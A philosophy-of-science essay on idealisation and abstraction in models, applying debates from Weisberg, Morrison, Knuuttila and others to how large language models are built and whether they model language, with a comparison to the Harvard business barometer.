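Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) report in *Deidealization* that Robert Batterman finds this defence paradoxical, because it justifies a falsehood by the prospect of removing it. They also doubt that modellers can usually reverse an idealisation, and they use Marcel Boumans's analysis of the phrase "other things being equal" to explain why. The phrase covers factors that the modeller assumes to be absent, factors that are present but too small to matter, and factors that matter but stay constant. For a pendulum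 clock, these might be draughts, the buoyancy of the air and the length of the rod, respectively. A steel rod lengthens by about 0.012% if the room warms by ten degrees, which makes the clock lose about five seconds a day, and the clockmaker can calculate this without changing the rest of the model. An economist may not know all the missing factors, and those factors may depend on one another, so that adding one changes how the existing parts of the model work. The economist then has to rebuild the model rather than just restore what is missing.

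Philosophers have since asked how much of an idealisation scientists should have to reverse. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard account of de-idealisation is itself too idealised. Using examples from physics, they relax the requirement on how close a corrected model must come to a more realistic one, and identify at least three kinds of procedure for checking an idealisation. If they are right, scientists may be justified in using a model that nobody can fully correct.

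Minimalist idealisation aims at a model containing only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon, with no plan to add the others. Boyle's law says that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Textbooks derive it by assuming that the molecules never collide, although in ordinary air each molecule has several billion collisions a second. Michael Strevens argues that this false assumption helps the explanation by indicating that collisions make no difference to the law. Including them would complicate the derivation without explaining the law any better. Batterman also thinks that adding detail to a minimal model is "self-defeating", but he denies that such a model explains by isolating the main causes. He thinks idealisations can explain by showing which details are irrelevant. The Ising model fits his account well, because the magnets and fluids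 that share its critical behaviour have very different parts.

In Weisberg's remaining kind, multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one serves all their purposes, as with the liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus. Because Weisberg sorts idealisations by the modeller's reasons, the same false assumption can belong to different kinds. One physicist may ignore friction because the full equation is too hard, and another because friction barely affects the period.

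### Infinite systems and Morrison's later view

In *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), Morrison argued that scientists cannot correct away certain mathematical abstractions, even in principle, and that some explanations depend on them. She used the two terms nearly the opposite way from this report, with "idealisation" for omitting features and "abstraction" for modifying them. Her uncorrectable abstractions are therefore idealisations in Jones's sense.

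One of her main examples is the phase transition, such as boiling or the sudden appearance of magnetism. Physicists calculate a system's free energy F at temperature T from a sum over all its possible arrangements, where E is the energy of each arrangement and k is Boltzmann's constant:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT), F = −kT log Z

Physicists define a phase transition as a temperature at which F or one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. A finite Ising grid has finitely many arrangements, so Z is a sum of finitely many terms, each positive and smooth in T. Z and F are therefore smooth at every temperature above zero, and the grid has no phase transition. To get one, they let the number of spins go to infinity. A real magnet has a finite number of atoms, but putting the true number into the model removes the transition we wanted to explain. With the pendulum, by contrast, each correction brings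 the model closer to the facts.

One can reply that real transitions are only nearly sharp. In a three-dimensional grid with ℓ spins along each side, the transition is spread over a temperature range of roughly ℓ^(−1.6) times the critical temperature. A cube of iron one centimetre across has about forty million atoms along each side, so the range is about a trillionth of the critical temperature, far too narrow for any experiment to detect. The infinite grid therefore describes a finite magnet inexactly but extremely well. This reply fits a distinction drawn by John Norton, which Frigg discusses. For Norton, an approximation is an inexact description of the target itself, whereas an idealisation brings in another system, real or fictitious. A physicist who uses the infinite limit as an approximation need not suppose that there is an infinite magnet, even a fictitious one.

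The reply makes it doubtful that magnets need anything infinite to change phase. It is weaker against Morrison's claim about explanation, because physicists' explanation of why different materials share the same critical exponents uses the infinite limit. Her similar argument about infinite populations in genetics is less persuasive, because geneticists can put the true population size back and use the formula for genetic drift to calculate the error.

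### Does somebody have to know the truth?

Galileo believed that a pendulum takes the same time over wide swings as over narrow ones. A physics teacher who writes T = 2π√(L/g) on the board implies the same but knows it is false. Levy, quoted by Knuuttila and Morgan, defines idealisation as "a deliberate introduction of falsehood into a representation", so for him the teacher idealises and Galileo was simply mistaken. Jones's test for idealisation is only whether the description departs from its target in the relevant way, which scientists may discover long afterwards.

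Frigg sides with Jones and offers an example from climate science. Until the late 1990s, models of the global climate left out vegetation. This omission distorted the models because plants affect the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, and carbon affects temperature, which the models did represent. If plants had made no difference, the same omission would have been a mere abstraction, whatever anybody believed. The example shows that distortion depends on what the earth is like, but Levy could accept that and still call a distortion an error if nobody knew about it.

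The disagreement has practical consequences for a model that a program has fitted to data. Suppose a program looks for a formula in stopwatch readings of swings no wider than 5°. The width of the swing then changes the period by at most 0.05%, about a thousandth of a second, which is too little to measure with a stopwatch. The program will very likely return a period that does not depend on the width. This is the teacher's formula, but nobody decided to ignore the width. The result contains an idealisation by Jones's criterion but an error by Levy's, at least until someone who knows about wide swings notices the omission and decides to keep the formula anyway.

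Whichever term one prefers, Weisberg's Galilean and minimalist justifications both require someone to know something about the target. Scientists can't plan to correct a distortion they don't know about, and they can't claim that a model keeps only what makes a difference until they have found out what does. For the pendulum, they can look this up. For a fitted model of something less well understood, such as a language, it is unsettled whether a distortion only has to be harmless or whether someone also has to know that it is.

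## What does a language model leave out or distort, and who decides?

To judge whether a distortion is harmless, one has to know how it got into the model. Tarja Knuuttila's account is useful here because it begins with how people make models rather than with how well models match their targets. In *Modelling and representing*, Knuuttila (2011) describes a model as a concrete artefact that its makers deliberately limit to make certain scientific questions easier to study. The London Underground map, for instance, distorts distances, which makes it easier to see where to change trains. In *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, Knuuttila (2021) adds that the same simplification usually helps with some questions and hides others. The map's distorted distances, for example, make it unreliable for deciding whether to walk.

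Knuuttila agrees with Morgan and Morrison that people learn from models by building and manipulating them, but thinks that models' independence from theory and data is not enough to explain how. People also need something they can work on, such as marks on paper or a running program. She calls a model's formats and materials its representational means, which include a mode, such as algebra or diagrams, and a medium, such as ink or a digital computer.

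These means can add to a model or take something away from it, though philosophers often treat them as transparent. Scale models are an example. Galileo noticed that a large ship taken out of the water may break under its own weight. A 1:100 model in the same wood has a millionth of the ship's weight, but its beams have a ten-thousandth of the cross-section, so each square centimetre of wood carries only a hundredth of the load. The model will therefore sit safely on a shelf even if the ship would break on land.

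### A parser and a language model

Knuuttila had developed the view earlier with the linguist Atro Voutilainen in *A Parser as an Epistemic Artifact* (2003). The paper discusses a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word in a sentence. Voutilainen had helped to develop Constraint Grammar, a type of parser that works by elimination. A dictionary gives each word every label it can have, so "saw" starts out as both a noun and a verb. Rules written by linguists then remove the labels that don't fit the context. In "the saw", a rule that forbids a verb directly after "the" leaves "saw" with only its noun label.

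Linguists can learn about English by working with such a parser, even if it resembles nothing in a speaker's head. If the dictionary lists "broken" only as a form of a verb, the rule will wrongly reject "broken" in "the broken chair", and the linguist has to decide whether "broken" is an adjective there or the rule needs an exception. Knuuttila and Voutilainen argue that models provide knowledge in many ways besides directly representing something, and that a parser can itself become an object of study. They also hold that nobody can understand such an artefact without considering the purposes of the people who make and use it.

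A parser and a large language model differ most in the purposes of their constraints. Linguists wrote the parser's rules to describe English, so when the parser fails they can look for the rule responsible. Engineers choose most of a large language model's constraints to make a program accurate, affordable or pleasant to use. Paul Humphreys, whom Knuuttila cites, would call the general design of the network a computational template, a method that scientists carry from one field to another because it gives results. Biologists use closely related networks to predict the shapes of proteins, so the design can't owe much to a theory of English. A linguist may still learn from a language model, but has to find out afterwards which questions its constraints help with.

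### Choosing and cutting up the text

A corpus of text leaves out intonation, gesture and the setting of a conversation, and engineers then remove more. Ruyant writes in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that they delete repeated paragraphs, texts containing blacklisted words (notably insults and words with sexual connotations), texts whose language their software cannot identify, and low-quality texts. The software measures quality by how closely a text resembles trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Ruyant takes these details from descriptions of web corpora published in 2020 and 2021.

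Whether the deletions distort anything depends on what the model is meant to represent. Suppose a legal notice appears on a thousand websites and the engineers keep one copy. The model will greatly underestimate how often that wording appears online. But a linguist who wants to know what people write may prefer the cleaned corpus, since somebody wrote the notice only once. Engineers remove duplicates to improve performance, so any benefit to the linguist is a by-product.

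The other filters are harder to defend on scientific grounds. The blacklist removes whole texts, so blacklisting a word for a part of the body would also remove some medical pages and make words like "tumour" and "scan" rarer in the corpus. Selecting texts for their similarity to Wikipedia favours edited, explanatory prose over the way people write to their friends. A model that accurately represents the resulting corpus may therefore still misrepresent English.

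A program called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens. Ruyant reports that some language models divide "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". A linguist would divide it into the prefix "un-", the stem "desire" and the ending "-d". The first token combines the prefix with the first letter of the stem, and no token corresponds to "not" or to "desire".

This can happen because one common method of building a tokeniser starts from single letters and repeatedly joins whichever adjacent pair is most frequent in a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains "under" six times, "undo" three times and "sun" twice. The most frequent pair is u + n, which occurs eleven times, so the program joins it into "un". The most frequent pair is then un + d, which occurs nine times, so the program joins it into "und". After these two steps, the first token of "undesired" will be "und", although the prefix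 is "un".

Tokenisation omits nothing from the text, since joining the tokens restores the spelling. But if the target is how English forms words, tokenisation distorts it, because the tokens often don't match the parts English words are built from. The network's later layers may compensate by learning that these three tokens together behave much like "unwanted". The engineers' reasons are again practical. A fixed list of fragments, about fifty thousand in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), can spell words that never occurred in training, and it splits texts into far fewer pieces than a list of single letters would.

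### What a vector can express

The network next turns each token into a vector, and here linguistics did contribute an idea. The distributional hypothesis holds that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. One can see how it works from a table of counts. Suppose we count how often three words occur near "fur", "feed" and "engine" in some collection of texts:

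| | fur | feed | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector. A standard measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(cat, dog) = (8×7 + 6×8 + 0×1) / (√100 × √114) = 104/106.8 ≈ 0.97

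cos(cat, car) = (8×0 + 6×1 + 0×9) / (√100 × √82) = 6/90.6 ≈ 0.07

The counts put cats close to dogs and far from cars, although nobody entered any facts about animals.

The cosine measures how alike two words are, but not in what way. If "hot" appears near "water", "weather" and "engine" 5, 5 and 1 times, and "cold" appears near them 5, 4 and 1 times, their cosine is 0.99, although they are opposites. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent the fact that all cats are animals but not all animals are cats. It does not reflect how common a word is either, since multiplying every count for "cat" by ten leaves it unchanged. And if we represent a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same vector.

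Language models overcome some of these limits. Their vectors are much longer (over ten thousand entries in GPT-3), training sets the entries, and each layer revises them according to context. The network also uses the positions of tokens, so its output can depend on who chased whom. But the vector format reserves no place for the subject of a sentence or for the part that a "not" applies to. If a network represents these, the information may be spread over many entries.

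Vectors are also hard for people to read. Knuuttila cites experiments by Jiajie Zhang, who found that presenting the same abstract structure in different forms changed how people understood it. People seem to find pictures easier than digits. A linguist can check a tree diagram of a sentence by eye, but needs further programs to interpret ten thousand numbers.

Engineers have a strong practical reason for using vectors. Storing a separate probability for every sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take up to 10⁵⁰ numbers. With vectors, what the network learns from sentences about cats carries over to sentences about dogs that were never in the corpus. Here the practical reason and the linguistic hypothesis support the same choice.

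### Context, prediction and post-training

A network can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context length. Schüle mentions older statistical models that used about three words, early transformers (the kind of network described above) with 512 tokens, and models that by 2024 could take in several hundred thousand. For a context length of n, the engineers have in effect assumed that

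P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = P(xₜ | xₜ₋ₙ, …, xₜ₋₁)

so nothing further back makes any difference to the next token. Like leaving friction out of the equation for the swing, this makes the model false. With a limit of 512 tokens, a character's name on the first page of a novel cannot affect a prediction on the tenth.

The limit came from the amount of computation required rather than from a theory of memory. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 512 tokens to 256,000 makes the text 500 times longer but requires 250,000 times as many comparisons. Engineers lengthened the context as soon as they could handle the computation, so the limit is a good example of Galilean idealisation. Whether the change was an improvement again depends on the target. A whole novel now fits, which brings the model closer to the text but takes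 it further from a human reader, who cannot recall the exact wording of the previous two hundred pages.

The training objective, predicting the next token, omits the writer's reasons for writing. Working from left to right does not in itself distort the probabilities of the text, because the identity

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

holds for any distribution at all, and one could just as well multiply from the last word to the first. If the target were how people speak, it would be a distortion, since speakers often know roughly what they are going to say before they begin. The objective also treats all tokens alike. Halving the probability of the correct token costs one bit, whether the token is "not" in a doctor's instructions or "very" in an advertisement.

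Engineers use this objective mainly because the text supplies the answers, so they can train on enormous amounts of it. Schüle also gives a theoretical reason, which is that a sentence can usually continue in several ways, so chance seems to be part of how people use language. Other networks learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and Schüle expects them to form similar internal representations. If so, the left-to-right order may not matter much.

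In post-training, developers deliberately change how the model writes, and Ruyant calls the results "intentional biases". In a common version, they score the model's answers with a reward r and look for the distribution with the highest average reward, less a penalty of β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model q. The best solution is

q*(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Suppose the base model gives a blunt reply a probability of 0.6 and a polite one 0.4, the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The new weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, so the polite reply rises to about 83%. The new figure is false as a description of the people who wrote the corpus, and the developers know it. But two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds, so if raters do not care whether an answer contains "sofa" or "couch", the ideal solution keeps the base model's odds between the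 two words. Actual training only approximates this solution.

### Simplifications that the network learns

Engineers make all the choices described so far, but they do not choose what a network comes to ignore during training. In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner explains how convolutional networks, which classify images, can arrive at abstractions that nobody has designed. The paper starts from an old puzzle. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. One popular answer is that we form the idea by leaving out whatever triangles don't have in common, which requires us to be able to find what they do have in common already. That is difficult because two pictures of a triangle may share hardly any pixels.

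Buckner's alternative is transformational abstraction. Position, size and angle of view are nuisance variables, which change the pixels without changing what the picture shows. The network converts the image, layer by layer, into formats in which these variables matter less, until pictures of chairs are closer to one another than to pictures of anything else. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience that likens the categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, which the network has to unfold.

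Two operations do much of the work. A filter checks for a small pattern at every position, and pooling combines the responses from neighbouring positions, for instance by keeping only the strongest. Here is a toy version with three rows of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light:

A = 0 0 0 0 1 1
B = 0 1 1 1 1 1
C = 0 0 0 0 0 0

Suppose three rows of pixels are A (0 0 0 0 1 1), B (0 1 1 1 1 1) and C (0 0 0 0 0 0). A and B both contain an edge and C doesn't, yet A differs from B in three pixels and from C in only two. If we subtract each pixel from its neighbour on the right, A becomes 0 0 0 1 0, B becomes 1 0 0 0 0, and C is still all zeros. Keeping only the largest number in each row then gives 1 for A and B and 0 for C. This preserves the presence of an edge while discarding its position, which deleting pixels can't do in general. In a real network, engineers decide to include filters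 (like the subtraction) and pooling (like taking the largest number), and training determines which patterns the filters respond to.

Ordinary transformers do not have these operations, so Buckner's argument does not apply to them directly, but they may do something comparable with text. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the words between "keys" and "are" are a nuisance variable because they do not affect whether the verb should be singular or plural. A network that chose the correct verb form whatever words came in between would have abstracted from those words, and researchers can test whether a given network does this.

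### Can there be an idealisation that nobody intended?

A network may also learn a simplification that is false. Suppose it makes every verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. This rule works for "The keys to the cabinet are lost" but not for "Behind the curtains the window is open". No engineer chose the rule, and perhaps nobody knows about it. Philosophers disagree about whether to call it an idealisation.

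Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* lists idealisations at every stage of machine learning, including some that appear only during training, as when a network comes to rely on a convenient proxy instead of the real cause. For Sullivan, whether something is an idealisation depends on how the result of the mathematics relates to the target. She follows Arnon Levy in treating abstraction as a relation between two representations and idealisation as a relation between a model and the world, but she does not adopt his condition that somebody introduce the falsehood deliberately. We can therefore find out whether a late layer is more abstract than an early one by comparing the two, but to find out whether the network idealises English we also have to look at English.

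Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also leaves intentions out of the definition. He calls a model highly idealised if it omits or drastically distorts most of the important features of its target, so that users cannot say what many of its parts stand for. In a simple regression equation, nearly every variable stands for something that someone has measured. By contrast, physicists simulate fluids with lattice gas models, in which time moves in steps and everything happens on a flat grid. These models reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but the grid does not correspond to any feature of water. Duede thinks deep networks are more like lattice gas models. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but we have no general reason to believe that their individual units and weights do.

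Older definitions, such as Weisberg's in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, require intention, so they lead to the opposite answer. Woods, in *Virtuous distortion*, defines idealisations as statements known to be false and abstractions as the suppression of what is known to be true. By these definitions, the first-noun rule is neither as long as nobody knows about it. Carrillo and Knuuttila observe that philosophers who see idealisations as defects and those who see them as benefits have both assumed that they are deliberate.

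Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies to Sullivan. He accepts that engineers build idealising assumptions into networks, but denies that this is enough to make a network work like a physicist's simplified model. Physicists divide such a model into parts, say what each part stands for and reason from the parts to the target, whereas most users of a network only read off its predictions. Kieval thinks that designers can partly make up for this by building in what they know about the target. The designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, required the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as the distances in any real molecule do. Under this rule, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. An ordinary transformer has no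 comparable constraint taken from grammar. Kieval sets aside networks that scientists use as models of cognitive capacities, so his argument does not settle the case of a linguist who studies a network to learn about speakers.

Nobody in this dispute denies that the first-noun rule would be false of English and that no one chose it. Sullivan's usage is convenient because it lets researchers look for distortions in a trained network without first asking what its engineers intended. Knowing about the rule still matters, because a linguist unaware of it may draw false conclusions about English from the network. A linguist who has discovered it can use only sentences that begin with their subject, where the rule does little harm.

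The stricter definition also fails to separate the engineers' simplifications neatly from the network's. Engineers chose the procedure that splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", but they almost certainly did not intend that split and may not have known about it until somebody looked.

Carrillo and Knuuttila prefer not to define idealisation as misrepresentation. In *Holistic idealization* they compare two models of the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley treated it in 1952 as electric currents through the cell membrane, and Heimburg and Jackson treated it in 2005 as a compression wave travelling along the membrane. The models come from such different research programmes that it is often hard to say which feature of the nerve an assumption distorts. Carrillo and Knuuttila also argue that scientists cannot undo many idealisations one at a time without dismantling the model. Language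 models are an extreme case of this. An engineer who wanted to split "undesired" into its proper parts could not simply edit the list of tokens, because training has adjusted all the weights to the old tokens. Much of the network would need retraining, which fits Knuuttila and Morgan's view that removing an idealisation is a creative part of modelling.

### Base model, post-trained model or deployed system?

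A linguist who talks about "the model" may mean the base model, the post-trained model or the whole system that a company offers to the public. If the target is how a community writes, the base model is the best candidate, because developers have not yet trained it to depart from the corpus. But even the base model is not quite the network without guardrails that Grindrod imagines, because the blacklist and the quality filter have shaped what it learned.

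Scholars disagree about whether post-training matters for the study of meaning. Schüle argues that it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its semantic abilities largely intact, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities before developers introduced such training. He notes that Mollo and Millière disagree. The "sofa" and "couch" calculation gives Schüle some support, at least for features of language that the raters ignore. But his argument dates from 2024 and concerns training that adjusts a model's answers to guidelines. Kaplan's 2026 account of post-training includes teaching models to solve science problems and write code, which may well change more than the style of their answers.

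The deployed system is the hardest of the three to use as a model of language. Its answers also depend on the company's standing instructions, how the software picks tokens and any web pages it has just fetched. The company can change all of these overnight, so a linguist who repeats an experiment a month later may be studying something else. For a researcher who wants to know how chatbots affect their users, however, the deployed system is the right thing to study, as the target itself rather than as a model of anything.

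When a developer releases both a base model and its post-trained version, a linguist can learn more by comparing them than by studying either alone. The two models share a corpus, a tokeniser and a network design, so any systematic difference between them comes from post-training. If the base model produces double negatives in informal dialogue and the post-trained model avoids them, the linguist can attribute the difference to the developers' preferences rather than to English.

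## Is a language model independent enough of its data and of theory?

A base model follows its corpus closely, which makes it a good candidate for studying how people write, but it may follow the corpus too closely to be a mediator. Morgan and Morrison compare partial independence to a correlation. If two sets of figures correlate perfectly, the second adds nothing to the first, and if the correlation is zero, we can't learn anything about one from the other. A correlation in between shows how far the two are associated and gives us a starting point. A language model could fail at either extreme, by only repeating its corpus or by having so little to do with linguistic theory that linguists can't use it to test or improve a theory.

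### Is it only a model of its corpus?

Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes replacing the term "language model" with "corpus model", because the network learns only from its data and so takes on whatever biases the data have. Sahlgren (2008) had made a similar point about earlier programs that built word vectors from counts, arguing that they model "the meanings that are in the text" and not meanings in the world. In 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the software that opens it fills in an approximation.

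Chiang's comparison would be the most damaging if it were right, since nobody can learn about other pictures from a JPEG of one. Grindrod replies that engineers take trouble to prevent mere copying. They set aside some of the text, train the network on the rest and regularly check how well it predicts the part it has not seen. Here is an invented example, with losses in bits per token:

| Passes through the training text | Loss on training text | Loss on held-out text |
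|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

Both losses fall for the first four passes, so what the network learns from the training text also helps with other text. After that it improves only on the training text, by picking up details that do not recur elsewhere. This is overfitting, and the engineers would keep the version of the network saved after the fourth pass. A perfect copy of the training text would have zero training loss and would be the worst case of overfitting.

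Engineers also use regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every detail. GPT-3's developers used a kind called weight decay. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss + λ Σ wᵢ²

where the wᵢ are the network's weights and λ is a small positive number. One weight of 10 adds 100λ to the total, while ten weights of 1 add only 10λ. The network therefore keeps a large weight only if it reduces the loss enough to pay for itself, and a quirk of one document seldom does.

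These precautions reduce copying but do not eliminate it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave networks the beginnings of passages from their training text and counted how often the networks produced the next fifty tokens exactly. They estimated that GPT-J, which has six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its corpus. Larger networks memorised more, and all the networks were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in the training text.

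In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the upper limit on memorisation by training networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The networks could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Ladyman and Nefdt report that Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 250 billion bits, or an eighth of a bit per training token. Even with a good predictor of that generation, reproducing a text exactly took roughly two further bits per token, so Llama 2 could have stored only a small fraction of its corpus word for word. Most of its success at prediction must come from patterns that many texts share.

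Compression does not rule out being a scientific model either. Ladyman and Nefdt describe Kepler's laws as a lossy compression of the planets' orbits. Kepler worked them out from Tycho Brahe's observations, but they also hold to a good approximation for Uranus, which nobody discovered until 1781. Similarly, a language model can predict texts that people wrote after its training ended, whereas a JPEG stores only the image it was made from.

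Morgan and Morrison's remark about correlations therefore applies to the match between a network and particular documents. A perfect match with the distribution from which the documents were drawn would be very informative, because nobody can observe that distribution directly.

### From texts to a language

A network that predicts unseen text is more than a copy of its corpus, but it is harder to show that it has captured a language. Grindrod suggests that every public language has an "ultimate corpus" of all the texts that people could produce in it. The training text is a small sample of this corpus, and a network that generalises from the sample becomes sensitive to the rules behind both, including the conventions of the language. He adds that the sample must be representative.

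We can't use held-out text to check whether that condition is met, because engineers normally take it from the same collection as the training text. Suppose nine tenths of a collection is news and one tenth is conversation, and a network's loss is 2 bits per token on news and 5 on conversation. Its held-out loss is then 2.3, which looks respectable even though the network is bad at conversation, the kind of English people use most.

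The sentences in the ultimate corpus also have no obvious probabilities. "The capital of France is Lyon" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both possible English sentences, and the conventions of English do not make either more frequent. People write the second far more often because it is true. A network therefore lowers its loss on held-out text by learning geography as well as English. Grindrod accepts that networks learn a great deal besides linguistic conventions, but thinks it is enough for his purposes that they learn the conventions too.

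*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) treats this mixture as the main objection. It argues that the networks model texts, or the world as people have recorded it in texts, and not language as linguists understand it. Corpus linguists have long known that the effects of language are hard to separate from those of culture, and they adjust for this, but a language model does not.

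Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are models of more than their corpora. A corpus is a sample of everything that people say and write, so a network that predicts text from outside its corpus is to that extent a model of the larger body too. They compare this with cosmology, where physicists fit statistical models to large amounts of telescope data and look for patterns that reflect the universe. Such a model is still a model of the universe, even though it has some features that belong to the data and not to the sky. They also argue that a corpus would be unpredictable if it had no pattern of what is likely and possible, and that this pattern can't be completely independent of the pattern in the language.

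The last argument is sound but establishes little, since even a child's height and the price of milk are not completely independent. The comparison with cosmology is more useful because it shows what else is necessary. Astronomers know how a telescope works, so they can often tell a flaw in the mirror from a feature of a galaxy. Linguists know less about how a language, its speakers' beliefs and the habits of web publishing combine to produce a corpus, but they can still separate some of these influences. If a network prefers "Paris" to "Lyon", a linguist can attribute the preference to geography, and if it prefers "Paris is" to "Paris are", to English grammar. To make that distinction, the linguist has to use knowledge from outside the network.

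Ladyman and Nefdt also reply to Veres that developers train networks on human feedback and let them look things up, so the corpus is no longer the networks' only resource. That is true of assistants, but it doesn't help a linguist much, because feedback adds the raters' preferences rather than more English.

### The business barometer

Economists once relied on a model with a similar relation to its data. From 1919 the Harvard Economic Service sold businesses a forecast based on three curves, labelled speculation, business and money. *Models as Mediators* includes a chapter by Adrienne van den Bogaard on the Dutch version of this "barometer", which its makers based on statistics rather than economic theory.

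In *Interpretation of the Index of General Business Conditions*, Persons (1922) explains how he made the Harvard version. For monthly pig iron output, he drew a straight line to represent long-term growth, expressed each month's output as a percentage of the line and subtracted the usual percentage for that time of year. In an invented example, if the line stood at 2,000 and output was 1,800, output was 90% of the line. If output was usually 105% of the line in that month, the corrected figure was −15. Persons treated other series in the same way, sorted twelve of them into three groups according to when they reached their peaks and troughs, and averaged each group. Between 1903 and 1914, the speculation group turned first, then business, then money.

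Persons needed no theory of why this happened, but he did need the idea of a business cycle before he started. Because of that idea, he treated growth and the seasons as disturbances to remove. An economist interested in growth would have kept the straight line and thrown away the waves. Persons also left out the war years because he thought war had disrupted the normal relations among the curves.

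Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, point out that the curves fitted the pre-war years so well because Harvard's staff had searched those same years for series that would fit. In 1929 the three curves seem to have followed the crash instead of anticipating it. That spring the service warned of some recession, but in December it told subscribers that "a depression seems improbable".

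Fair and colleagues give a reason not to blame the barometer's optimism on its lack of theory. Irving Fisher, whose forecasts did rest on economic theory, was even more optimistic in 1930 and 1931. When Fair and colleagues analysed both sets of data with modern statistics, they found nothing to show that the optimism was unwarranted. The lack of theory caused a different problem. Harvard's staff noticed that low interest rates followed a slump in business and preceded the next boom, but they never settled which relation mattered. In a regular cycle of forty months, a curve that turns ten months after business also turns thirty months before business next turns in the same direction. The timing alone therefore can't show whether money drives business or the reverse.

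Jan Tinbergen's model of the Dutch economy did specify what caused what. van den Bogaard (2000), in *Het CPB, wiskunde en praktijk in wording*, identifies this as its advance over the barometer, which recorded only correlations. Tinbergen could calculate how much each party's remedy for the 1930s slump would help, and he proposed devaluing the guilder on that basis. His theory even changed the data. The model included national consumption, which nobody had measured properly, and the Dutch statistics office did not publish its first full national accounts until 1950.

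The economist Tjalling Koopmans later gave this kind of criticism its slogan, "Measurement without theory", when he attacked the business-cycle research of Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell. Economists continued to build barometers despite the criticism. *Grandeur en malheur van de conjunctuurbarometer* (Fase and van der Wielen, 1989) presents one that the Dutch central bank had recently built from five data series that tend to change direction before the economy does.

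A language model has predicted much better than the barometer did, and its makers test it on text they did not use to build it. But the makers start with a weaker conception of what they are looking for. The people who assemble a corpus assume that its documents belong together, for instance because all of them are in English. Nobody then removes geography from the text to isolate English, the way Persons removed growth from the pig iron figures to isolate the business cycle. A linguist who wants to use the network has to do this kind of separation afterwards, for example by comparing sentences that differ in grammar but not in subject matter.

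### Are language models theories?

If a network contained a theory of its own, linguists would not need to bring one to it. Grindrod sets out the two parts of Baroni's proposal that networks are linguistic theories. A network's design before training is a general theory, because it defines a space of possible grammars. The same network after training on English is a grammar of English, because it can predict whether an idealised speaker would accept a given sentence. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, also regards the networks as theories, arguing that they are precise, predict well and fit with psychology and neuroscience. He concludes that linguists can reject generative grammar, the tradition founded by Noam Chomsky, which explains language by rules that build sentences from nested phrases.

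One objection is that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, so we learn nothing about English from its success with English. Baroni and Piantadosi reply that some designs do much better than others. Transformers overtook recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary, and we can learn something from this about what processing language requires. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but related networks also work for proteins, so much of what makes the transformer's design work for sentences is probably not specific to language.

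Grindrod's own argument against the proposal relies on his requirement that a theory explain as well as predict. Taken at face value, a language model predicts the next word, which is not something linguists wanted a theory of. He allows that researchers can extract predictions about grammar and meaning from the network, and perhaps explanations too, but in that case the researchers are producing the theory.

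Grindrod uses a distinction from Weisberg to say what the networks are instead. Some scientists theorise directly from observations of their target, while modellers build a stand-in and study that. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, were a stand-in for the fish of the Adriatic after the First World War. The line between theories and models is not sharp, since physicists still use Niels Bohr's superseded theory of the atom as a model, but it is clear enough to show the weakness in Baroni's proposal. A linguist can read a written grammar to see which rule excludes a sentence. If a trained network excludes the same sentence, the linguist has to study the network to find out why, as a modeller studies a stand-in. Ladyman and Nefdt likewise think that language models can contribute to linguistic theory but fall short of being theories.

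Veres raises a separate difficulty for Piantadosi's conclusion about generative grammar. Networks trained on program code as well as prose can write working programs. Programming languages have symbolic rules, because people wrote those rules down and computers enforce them. A neural network's good performance therefore can't show that the system it has learned lacks such rules. A network's good English is not by itself a reason to give up generative grammar, just as nobody would give up the grammar of Python because a network writes good Python.

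### Independent or merely unconnected?

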